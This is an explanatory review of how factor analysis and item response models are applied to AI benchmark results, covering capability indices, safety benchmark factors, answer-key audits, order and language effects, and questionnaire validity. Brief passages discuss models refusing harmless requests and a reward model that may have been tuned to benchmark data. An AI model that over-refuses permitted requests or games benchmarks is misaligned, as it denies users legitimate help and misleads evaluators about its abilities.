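AI models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, whose operator runs every AI model under the same conditions. The twelve benchmarks range from academic knowledge and scientific coding to paid professional work. Across the 96 entries with a score on all twelve, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix was 9.53 out of a possible 12. The second was 0.91, well below the parallel analysis threshold of 1.57, which indicates a single factor.

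### One general factor

Earlier studies found a similar pattern. According to Zhu, Ilić and Gignac (2024) gave twelve tests to 591 language models and found an average correlation of 0.73. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in 29 models' results on 27 tasks. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used a few principal components of a score table to predict other results. The number of extra factors depends heavily on the counting rule. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks, partly by counting eigenvalues above 1, which can overstate the number.

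The general factor partly reflects how old and how large the models are. In a three-factor fit, a curve based on release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores on Zhu's first factor (R² = 0.505). Removing the effect of date from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. Among the more than 4,000 open models with public sizes in *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), larger models scored higher on the general factor, and this relation hardly varied between the people and companies that submitted the models.

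Pooling models of different ages makes benchmarks correlate more strongly. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and a benchmark-specific skill with a variance of 1. In a table covering several years, general ability might have a variance of 4, and two benchmarks would then correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. Among models released in the same few months, general ability might have a variance of only 0.5, and the same benchmarks would correlate at 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. A buyer choosing between current models may therefore learn less from a single index than the correlations across the whole leaderboard suggest.

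### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI puts AI models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

This is the 2PL curve with a whole benchmark in place of an item and a percentage score in place of a single answer. C is the AI model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The researchers fit the curve by minimising squared errors, with a penalty for large parameter values, and fix the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the curve predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. For its published index, Epoch applies the same method to data it keeps updating and rescales the units.

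The paper's table has 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, so only 19% of the cells are filled. Older models mostly took easier benchmarks and newer models took harder ones. Plain averages did badly under these conditions in Kang's simulations, so a fitted scale is a sensible choice here. Its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less certain because most AI models score near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think these estimates are probably too high.

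Some evidence suggests that the single scale is informative. Ho and colleagues compared models' capability on this scale with their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Some of that agreement comes from a shared trend, because capability and time horizon have both risen over the years.

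*Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents, fits a one-parameter model to those results and compares the resulting ranking of 74 AI models with Epoch's. The rank correlation was 0.84. If positions are roughly normally distributed, the two rankings would order about one pair of models in six differently.

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe an AI model's capabilities. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would work, and they report where it fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation. The first resembled their index, and Burnham called the second "Claudiness",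 meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

The index also depends on how benchmarks are divided up. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers stay the same. Specialised AI models can also get low scores while being very good at their own job. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, reports that Epoch acknowledges this limitation. *Frontier Lag* repeated its three main tests with two other measures of capability. Two findings held on both measures, but the third held on only one, so a study that relies on a single index should check its results with another.

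### What a second dimension adds

Zhu used four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require using tools, to test whether several factors are more useful than one score. Zhu hid each one in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. This gain was small but clear with linear methods. With methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the average predicted better than the three factors.

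The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor, and using three factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks. The results therefore suggest that the whole collection has a little more than one dimension, not that there is a separate economic ability. Zhu argues that parallel analysis and the prediction test have different thresholds. With 96 rows, a second factor has to be large to pass parallel analysis, but even a small improvement in prediction can be detectable.

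The first of the three factors, used alone, explained only 11% of the variation in the hidden scores. The researcher had rotated the factors and allowed them to correlate, which probably spread general ability across all three. The first factor in a rotated solution may therefore not be the general one, and a plain average can be a much better summary.

With item-level data from six benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues could compare more detailed structures. For each one, they measured the chance that, in data left out of the fit, the predicted value was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance was 90% with one general factor and 95% with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Six unrelated factors also reached 95%, but they reproduced the correlations between items less well because they left out any correlation between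 benchmarks.

The factors for individual benchmarks are hard to interpret. Flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random, so the leftover correlations don't simply follow the benchmark labels. Every structure also left some pairs of items correlated, which violates local independence.

Some of the remaining differences seem to come from training. Models that used a chat template, which usually indicates instruction tuning, scored much higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, and lower on the one for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may harm this kind of reasoning. The models also differ in many other ways, so showing this would require training copies of one model with and without instruction tuning.

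Ranking models by the general factor gave a similar order to the leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by the general factor. Hardy and colleagues attribute such changes to noise in the leaderboard. That may explain some of them, but the general factor also leaves out skills that a leaderboard may be meant to reward. A model that is exceptionally good at following instructions would lose that advantage in the new ranking even if the leaderboard had not overrated it.

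### Safety benchmarks and their factors

Safety scores fit a single dimension much less well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 134 AI models' positions on the eight benchmarks, allowing the factors to correlate, and chose three factors. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, loads on the first factor in the opposite direction from the others.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
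|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text similarity, a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01, but it correlated with contextual harm at 0.65.

The last column suggests another reading of the factors, which is that they reflect how the benchmarks are scored. All four benchmarks in the first group use a language model as the judge, while both in the last group use string matching, which looks for set phrases. If some AI models word their refusals in ways that string matching misses, AdvBench and Health-ORSC will correlate for that reason alone. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, so by content it belongs with HarmBench. The difference in scoring method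 may explain why they are in separate groups. Evaluators could test this by having a language model rescore the stored AdvBench answers and then repeating the factor analysis.

The number of factors is also uncertain. The first column of figures below comes from the positions on the eight benchmarks. The other two columns come from multidimensional models fitted directly to 5,055 items. BIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better. The average probability is a geometric mean calculated from the reported likelihood for AI models left out of the fit.

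| Factors | Variance explained | Average probability of the observed answers | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | 69% | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | 77% | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | – | 68.4% | 582,976 |

One factor is clearly too few. BIC and one version of parallel analysis favour two factors, while another version favours three. A common fit index passes its usual threshold of 0.95 only with three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use three but say that they can't settle the number of factors, and that only the need for at least two is robust. That reading is fair, because the third factor rests mainly on two benchmarks whose positions correlate at 0.58, and the shared scoring method gives another reason to doubt it.

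The researchers' split-half check suggests that their priors made the item estimates more reliable. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half of the AI models and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other half. Without priors, the items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a prior pulls both sets of estimates towards the same values. However, the researchers report that their priors changed the extreme estimates and left most of the others alone.

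Even so, whether items need separate discriminations isn't settled. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, but the equal-discrimination model had the better BIC on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to BIC's large penalty for hundreds of extra parameters, and note that the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. Some of that spread is likely to be estimation error, because the data cover only around 170 AI models.

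### Which direction a safety average should run

Averaging benchmarks that reward opposite behaviour makes the result harder to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to recover the resulting ranking from 25 adaptively chosen items. The short test's ranking correlated with the full ranking at 0.79, and at 0.96 after they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores. Reversing them in the average of all eight benchmarks raised the correlation for 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any method of choosing items produced.

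But the reversed average measures something different, because it is highest for an AI model that refuses every request, even harmless ones. The original average is highest for a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, which is closer to what most users want. It needs a longer test because its components partly cancel, but that is a poor reason to abandon it. Reporting the two kinds of benchmark separately, as the researchers recommend, avoids having to choose between the two averages.

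### Short tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built a fixed 25-item test for each factor. They chose the items using three-quarters of the AI models, tested the items on the rest, and repeated this for 20 random splits. For comparison, they drew random sets of items from the same benchmarks.

| Test | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
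|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing items adaptively helped most with truthfulness rankings and hardly at all with contextual harm. Adaptive tests of about ten items are 97–99% shorter than the full HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard. Ten random items are just as short, so the fair comparison is accuracy. The adaptive tests had 18–34% less error than random selection at ten items and 4–21% less at 25. At 50 items, random selection recovered the full score as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. This makes sense because a random sample represents the whole benchmark, while an adaptive test favours the items that best separate AI models.

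Adaptive selection is worthwhile when evaluators can run only a handful of items, such as when they check every version of an AI model during training. With 50 items or more, a random sample is usually good enough and doesn't depend on old calibrations. When used as an audit, person fit flagged uneven patterns of answers but mostly missed shifts that affected all items alike.

### Ai2's BenchMIRT

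*BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) studies reasoning and safety together by fitting a multidimensional item response model to the results of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The fit used no information about what each benchmark measured. It produced two main dimensions, which the researchers named general reasoning and safety. Both dimensions reappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis from scratch.

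The table shows how AI models' positions on each dimension correlate with their scores on seven of the benchmarks. Ai2 prints most of the safety correlations as negative without explaining why. Because the direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary, the signs in the safety column are reversed here so that a higher position means safer answers on HarmBench.

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
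|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic language | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge (lower knowledge scores higher) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

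BBQ and WMDP are usually grouped with safety benchmarks, but in these fits their scores mostly track general reasoning. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and an AI model has to keep track of who did what as well as avoid a stereotype about age. A low score may therefore reflect poor reading. WMDP scores tend to fall as reasoning improves, because the benchmark gives credit for not knowing dangerous facts. Averaging the two would combine benchmarks that largely measure the same dimension in opposite directions.

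Questions within a single benchmark can also follow different dimensions. HarmBench's standard questions follow the safety dimension much more closely than its copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. WildJailbreak's 250 harmless prompts lean towards general reasoning, unlike its 2,000 harmful ones. These findings are more useful than a single label for each benchmark because they let an evaluator report the groups separately.

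BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a baseline that assumes an AI model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. This comparison doesn't show how much BenchMIRT's second dimension contributes, because the baseline ignores differences in difficulty, which a one-dimensional item response model would capture. If half the questions were trivial and half impossible, the baseline would be right only half the time, while a one-dimensional model would be right almost every time.

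Ai2 also reports that the most informative 10% of questions gave nearly the same results for reasoning and safety as the full set. The researchers picked those questions from the same benchmarks they had used to fit the model, so this was an easier test than Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' trials on unseen AI models. For ranking models on held-out questions, the plain benchmark average did slightly better than BenchMIRT. All 100 language models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the calibrations need checking on current ones.

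### Finding faulty items

Item parameters can also reveal wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted a four-parameter model to 114 AI models' answers on seven benchmarks:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

The new ceiling parameter, d, is the chance that an extremely strong AI model agrees with the key. Each item was fitted twice, with d fixed first at 1 and then at 0. If the second fit is better, stronger models are more likely to reject the key, which suggests that the key may be wrong. One flagged item was about business etiquette in Japan, and its preferred answer was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

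Land and Bikel chose AI models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated below 0.8, to keep near-copies from distorting the results. Of the 200 items that their item response method ranked as most suspicious, 95% had wrong answer keys, not counting items with no clear best answer. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key, reached 91.5%. The difference is about seven items in 200, so a benchmark's maintainers could start with the simple count. The item response method did better further down the list.

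The wrong keys had two main sources. Automatic rules for building benchmarks sometimes favoured an answer that met a formal requirement over the better one, and new benchmarks copied errors from older datasets. Other flagged items had no single best answer, for example because two options were the same.

These precision figures depend on labels from another AI model, GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may then label the item faulty. Land and Bikel inspected flagged items by hand to identify the causes, but human experts should still check each key before anyone changes it. The method also can't detect an error that every AI model handles the same way. Land and Bikel separately examined items that all the models got wrong.

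The flagged items can also reveal unusual AI models. One reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong answer keys, while its peers agreed with 38%. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Which explanation is right can't be determined from its answers alone.

### From a factor to a trait

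Researchers choose the names for the patterns of correlations that a program finds. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named one pattern "truthfulness", but one of its two benchmarks is Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that an AI model should refuse, so the name describes only the other benchmark. They say their names summarise which benchmarks go together and are not necessarily validated constructs. That is reasonable, but readers of a leaderboard are likely to see only the names. An evaluator can reduce the risk of misleading them by listing the benchmarks next to each name.

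The factors also depend on which benchmarks are included. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, answering harmless requests was the opposite of refusal strictness. In BenchMIRT, WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell mostly under the general reasoning factor. The two studies used different AI models and questions, but another likely cause is that only BenchMIRT included reasoning benchmarks, so the other analysis had no items that could reveal a reasoning factor. Ai2 acknowledges that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Refitting the safety data with a few reasoning benchmarks added would show how much their absence affected the result.

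A high share of variance can likewise come from the choice of benchmarks. If four benchmarks are unrelated, no component explains more than 25% of the variance. Adding three exact copies of the first benchmark raises the first component's share to 4/7, or 57%, although the AI models have not changed. A collection with many similar refusal tests will produce a large refusal factor in the same way. The 77% figure therefore measures how compactly three factors describe these eight benchmarks and doesn't show whether they measure safety.

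Defenders of factor models can argue that a summary doesn't need to measure a real trait to be useful. This is a good argument for using the Epoch index to track progress, since the index combines results from a very incomplete table and predicts other measurements fairly well. The argument doesn't justify treating a high score as evidence of a particular ability or of safe behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that this requires evidence that a factor agrees with other measures of the same thing and predicts outcomes outside the benchmarks.

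## Whether a position holds across wording, language and behaviour

If a latent trait drives a model's answers, the model's position should stay the same when an item changes in form but keeps its meaning, and it should predict what the model does outside the test. Researchers have to change the items or give the model a different task to check this, because fitting the same response table again can't test either prediction.

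A shift in positions affects the comparison between models only when the models shift by different amounts. Suppose two models have positions of 1.0 and 0.4 on an English questionnaire. If a Spanish version puts them at 1.5 and 0.9, the gap between them is unchanged. If it puts them at 0.6 and 0.9, their order has reversed, and we can't say which model is higher without naming a language. We also need repeated runs, because a gap of 0.6 is weak evidence of a difference if each position moves by 0.5 from one run to the next.

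### Choices that depend on the order of the options

A model's choice between two options can depend on the order in which they appear. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave seven models pairs of options that differed in expected return and risk. It presented each pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same slot twice, and so chose a different option each time. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one option was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where one option had the better return and the other the lower risk, and in 42% of those where the options were equally attractive according to the fitted preferences.

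These rates alone don't show that the models favour a particular slot. A model that picks its favourite option 70% of the time, regardless of order, will pick the same slot twice in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs. To detect such a preference, we have to count how often the models pick each slot. The paper also reports a position bias in the models' logits, the raw scores behind their choices, so randomness probably doesn't fully explain the rates.

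*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that order effects are how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, so a model that answers "A" in both orders has no strong preference. Counting such pairs as 50–50 substantially improved the fit to the model's other choices. That supports averaging over both orders, but it doesn't show that order effects express indifference, because a small, constant bias towards the first option would also change the answer only in close comparisons.

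Averaging over the two orders keeps the direction of a model's preference but understates its strength when the model is strongly pulled towards whichever option comes first. Let d be the model's preference for option X and α its pull towards the first option. The chance of choosing X is σ(d + α) when X comes first and σ(d − α) when it comes second. With d = 1 and α = 3, the two chances are 98% and 12%, which average 55%, compared with 73% without the pull. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead estimates α together with the preferences, which avoids this problem if the pull is the same for every pair.

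The order of the answer options often has little effect on a model's answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the option listed first gained only 2.1 percentage points on average. For 82.7% of item-model combinations, the answer was the same in all 33 draws, 12 of which reversed the order. But order moved GPT-5 mini's yes-or-no answers by as much as 23 points.

Order seems to matter more on contested policies. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) uses issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. Each item sets two stances against each other on a five-point scale, so a model can't support both in one answer. Neither stance naturally comes first, so Nikolaev presented them in both orders. The models rarely gave neutral answers and were often incoherent, but where they took a stance, they agreed with one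 another remarkably closely.

Averaging the two orders could make this incoherence look like neutrality, as it would have for the base version of Mistral Nemo. Agreement between models also needs careful interpretation, because models may be coherent mainly on issues where most of their training data favoured the same position.

### What a yes-or-no answer contains

Another simple check is to ask a model whether it approves of an action, and then whether it opposes that action. Its answers may contradict each other because it favours the word "no", whichever option comes last, or whichever verdict affirms the question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes with 1.35 million trials on twenty moral dilemmas. The trials covered ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning the models could do.

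Each dilemma offers a course that causes harm or breaks a moral rule for a greater good, and a course that follows the rule. Let p₊ be the chance that a model endorses the first course when "yes" stands for it, as in "Do you approve?". Let p₋ be the chance when "no" stands for it, as in "Do you oppose?". Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1, and pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋.

If a model says "yes" to "approve" 20% of the time and "no" to "oppose" 90% of the time, its stance is 0.1 and its pull is −0.7. It has hardly any stance and usually says "no" to both questions. The first question alone would suggest strong disapproval, and the second alone would suggest almost no opposition.

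Huang then reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no". A preference for a word stays the same after this change, while a preference for a position changes sign. Half the sum of the two contrasts is therefore the word part, and half their difference is the position part. Further trials replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to measure any remaining preference for the affirmative verdict, that is, approving when asked about approval and opposing when asked about opposition. The table shows three configurations, with Luna's position part calculated from the other figures.

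| Configuration | Contrast, "yes" first | Position part | Word part | Pull towards affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models favoured the word "no" and the last option, although some of their replies were unreadable. Printing "no" first would reduce Sonnet's contrast from −0.91 to −0.49. Luna had the largest pull towards the affirmative verdict, and this pull appeared with every set of labels for which Huang ran the full test. Luna still looks almost unbiased in the yes-or-no test. That test can't separate the word from the verdict, so a pull towards "no" may have cancelled the pull towards affirming.

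Reasoning reduced some of these effects. Sonnet 4.5's contrast moved towards zero by 0.70, and Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting. But models don't always reason when asked to, and at the low setting Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

Despite these effects, most of the models had a recognisable stance on each dilemma. Huang also asked them to rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction. The difference between the two ratings gives a stance from −1 to +1, written θ here because it serves as the model's position. θ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent forms, far less than the largest yes-or-no contrasts.

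A two-parameter curve connects the ratings to the yes-or-no answers:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s).

The offset m measures how far the form of the question shifts the answer, and a small s means that the model switches abruptly from one course to the other. With m = 0.4 and s = 0.3, the two forms give 79% and 21% when θ = 0, but 99% and 84% when θ = 0.9. The same offset produces a gap of 58 points on a close dilemma and 15 on one where the model leans clearly, so a test made of easy moral questions could make a highly susceptible model look robust. Gemini 3 Flash had a small overall contrast partly because only three of its dilemmas were close. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 and still had an offset near zero on the word "yes", which is much better evidence of robustness than a small contrast on easy questions.

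Finally, Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it. The models committed to a course of action in about 97.5% of responses, and two families of judges almost always agreed on which one. The resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. This is good evidence that a stable stance can lie behind unstable yes-or-no answers. But each comparison used at most 18 familiar dilemmas, which the models may have seen in training. The evidence also concerns differences between dilemmas within one model, and Huang doesn't claim that a score of 0.4 means the same amount of support in two different models.

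### From questionnaires to free writing

Röttger and colleagues raised a broader doubt in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found that models' answers to the Political Compass, a popular political questionnaire, changed with the way the prompt forced a choice, and often differed from what the same models wrote in open-ended replies. These findings made it reasonable at the time to suspect that many published positions came largely from the questionnaire format. Huang's results show that this suspicion was too strong for moral dilemmas, where ratings, balanced questions and free text largely agreed, but they don't settle the matter for politics.

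Later studies of political bias moved towards the writing tasks that people actually give to language models. Bruinsma and colleagues, for example, used speeches and policy briefs. These tasks have no answer options, but the prompt still influences the response. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compares two ways of producing realistic prompts: filling in templates and having a language model write them from scratch. The two methods differ in how strongly their prompts express a stance, so they can yield different measurements of the same model.

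Free-text replies also need a judge to score them. In that study, agreement between three judge models was 0.91 for replies to templates and 0.82 for replies to model-written prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The second set of replies was more hedged and nuanced. The middle score covered balanced, ambivalent and noncommittal answers, so two models could get the same score for quite different behaviour. Explicit refusals had their own category. On Russia and Ukraine, agreement was much lower, and the American and European judges agreed more with each other than with DeepSeek. Free text is probably closer to what users see, but an evaluator should check that changing the judge or the method of writing prompts doesn't change how the models rank.

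### The same questions in other languages

Translating an item changes it much more than swapping the order of two options does, and it affects items with correct answers too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested 102 models on the same 250 mathematics problems in eleven languages, and 103 models on the same 400 knowledge questions in seven. If items kept their properties in translation, a problem that was hard in German should also be hard in Russian.

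Items partly kept their order of difficulty across languages. Under the one-parameter model, the average rank correlation of item difficulties between two languages was 0.50 for mathematics and 0.52 for knowledge. The correlation reached 0.72 between German and Russian but was only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Science questions kept their order better than other questions. The average correlation for item discrimination was only about 0.10 on both tests.

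Estimation error alone probably can't explain such a low correlation between languages. If discriminations from separate fits in one language correlated at only 0.5, even perfectly stable items would correlate at about 0.5 between languages. But the researchers refitted the data on separate halves of the models and report strong agreement within each language. An item that separates strong from weak models in English may therefore do little to separate the same models in Swahili.

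To build a short test, the researchers chose the most informative half of the items, then compared how the short test and the full knowledge test ranked unseen models. The median rank correlation was 0.93 when they used only the 2PL difficulties and 0.83 when they also used the discriminations. Evaluators who build a short test in one language should therefore recalibrate it before using it in another, or use a random sample of items.

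The study also looked for *differential item functioning*, where an item is unusually hard or easy for one group even after allowing for the group's overall level. The researchers used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors to align each language with English, then measured how far every other item moved. They traced the instability to particular items. The method assumes that the anchors are stable, and it can't show which language has the "right" difficulty.

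An item's difficulty may shift between languages because of a translation error or because of a real weakness in the models. For example, a translator may have dropped the word "each" from a problem about prices, in which case restoring it should fix the item. But the translation may also be accurate and use a word that models have rarely seen in that language. Rewriting the item to avoid that word would hide the weakness. Bilingual experts can check for translation errors. To test for the second cause, evaluators can give the models several independent translations and see whether the difficulty remains.

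### Political positions in other languages

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. Each model answered every statement in a separate call and completed the questionnaire four times in each language. The questionnaire gives a position on an economic axis and one on a social axis.

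Of the ten pairs formed by the five models, four or five changed order relative to English, depending on the language and the axis. Unrelated rankings would produce five reversals on average. This suggests that English results alone are a poor basis for ranking models politically, although some of the reversals involve models with nearly equal positions, and five models is a very small sample.

Translation faults don't seem to be the main cause of the shifts between languages. The broad pattern remained when the researchers replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with independent machine translations. But particular shifts changed in size, and some changed direction when they reworded the statements or used another questionnaire. So the evidence that language affects the answers is stronger than the evidence that French makes a given model more left-wing.

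Other studies disagree about how large these effects are. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Helwe and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen models in 33 languages and found that changing the language moved the models' positions about two and a half times as far as assigning them a nationality. Weeber and colleagues (2026) found negligible overall differences between five Western European languages. They used 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires and kept only the six of fifteen models that passed their robustness checks. That screening may explain much of the disagreement, because a model that changes its answer after a small rewording is also likely to change it after a translation. The close relationship between the five languages may also contribute.

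*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft by Han and Liu, compares models' answers in English with their answers in Chinese, using both simplified and traditional characters. It uses 260 items from the World Values Survey, which has official versions in all three. The researchers asked each of four models every question 300 times in each version and compared the full distributions of answers. When they mapped these distributions by similarity, the answers grouped by language more than by model, with English on one side and the two forms of Chinese close together.

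However, a model's answers to most individual questions differed little between languages. The two findings are compatible because a map of 260 questions can reflect large shifts on a minority of them. The omission of some sensitive questions from the simplified Chinese version can't explain the main split, since the traditional version omitted none and also differed from English.

Han and Liu also fitted an item response model for ordered answers and again found larger differences between languages than between models. Like the fit in *The Masked Advantage*, theirs keeps each item's parameters the same in every language, so it treats any difference between languages as a difference in the AI model. The draft therefore shows that a model's answers depend on the language, but not how much of the change comes from the model's stance and how much from the items.

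Further checks would help distinguish a faulty translation from a difference in stance. A faulty translation should shift most models' answers to one item, and the shift should disappear once the translation is corrected. A difference in stance should shift answers to many related items in a consistent political direction, persist across new translations and also appear in free writing. Lim and Röttger (2026) built a dataset suited to testing free writing, with 36,000 realistic writing prompts on 60 American and Chinese political issues. It varies the language of the prompt and the country of the developer separately. Bilingual people could also answer both versions of an item. If their answers differ too, the wording is at least part of the cause.

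### Whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour

A position that never changed could still be useless if it described only how a model fills in questionnaires. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on three psychological questionnaires developed for people, then compared the scores with how the models handled related tasks.

| Trait | Task | What counted as more of the trait |
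|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for men and women | More gender-stereotyped wording |
| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users | Better-off neighbourhoods for white users |
| Moral values | Advise on a dilemma | Advice that upholds the value in question |

In a reliability check, most models answered rephrased items about as consistently as 150 American participants did. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon usually left at least 75% of answers unchanged. Reversing the answer options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, about what random choice would produce on a scale with five or six options.

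The correlations between questionnaires had the same directions that psychologists find in people. Across models, sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, respect for authority with benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure but need men's protection) at 0.43, and concern for fairness with hostile sexism at −0.37. Even if the 17 models were independent, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.47 would run from about 0 to 0.8, and many of the models came from the same families. A general tendency to agree with statements could also produce the two positive correlations, as it did on Meyer and colleagues' neuroticism items.

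Questionnaire scores predicted behaviour poorly. After excluding one model that didn't follow the task instructions, Jung and colleagues found negative or weakly positive correlations between questionnaire and task results among the other 16. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, so models with lower questionnaire scores tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and generosity in its letters for women.

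Safety training could explain the reversal. A model may have learned to reject an openly sexist statement without learning to write similar letters for men and women. Larger models within a family tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more bias in their housing recommendations. This fits the explanation, but the study doesn't test it directly.

Jung and colleagues used only one task for each trait, and warmth in a reference letter isn't the same thing as hostility towards women, so another task might agree better with the questionnaire. Still, a company that wants a model to write references should test the references, because the questionnaire score was misleadingly reassuring here. Aldahoul and colleagues' issue scores also predicted which side a model would favour in conversation only about half the time.

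Positions based on correct answers have a better record of predicting behaviour. Ho and colleagues' capability scale predicted the length of the tasks AI models could complete, although both measures are also higher for newer models. Answering a hard question and completing a hard task both require a model to succeed at something, whereas rejecting a sexist statement and writing a fair letter may depend on separate parts of its training.

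### Differences between models and processes inside one

A questionnaire designed for humans can also fail on language models because its items group together differently than they do in people. Jung and colleagues report that Peereboom and colleagues (2025) and Sühr and colleagues (2025) ran factor analyses of personality tests on language models and found arbitrary factors that didn't match the human ones. An "extraversion" score would then add up items that don't group together in these models.

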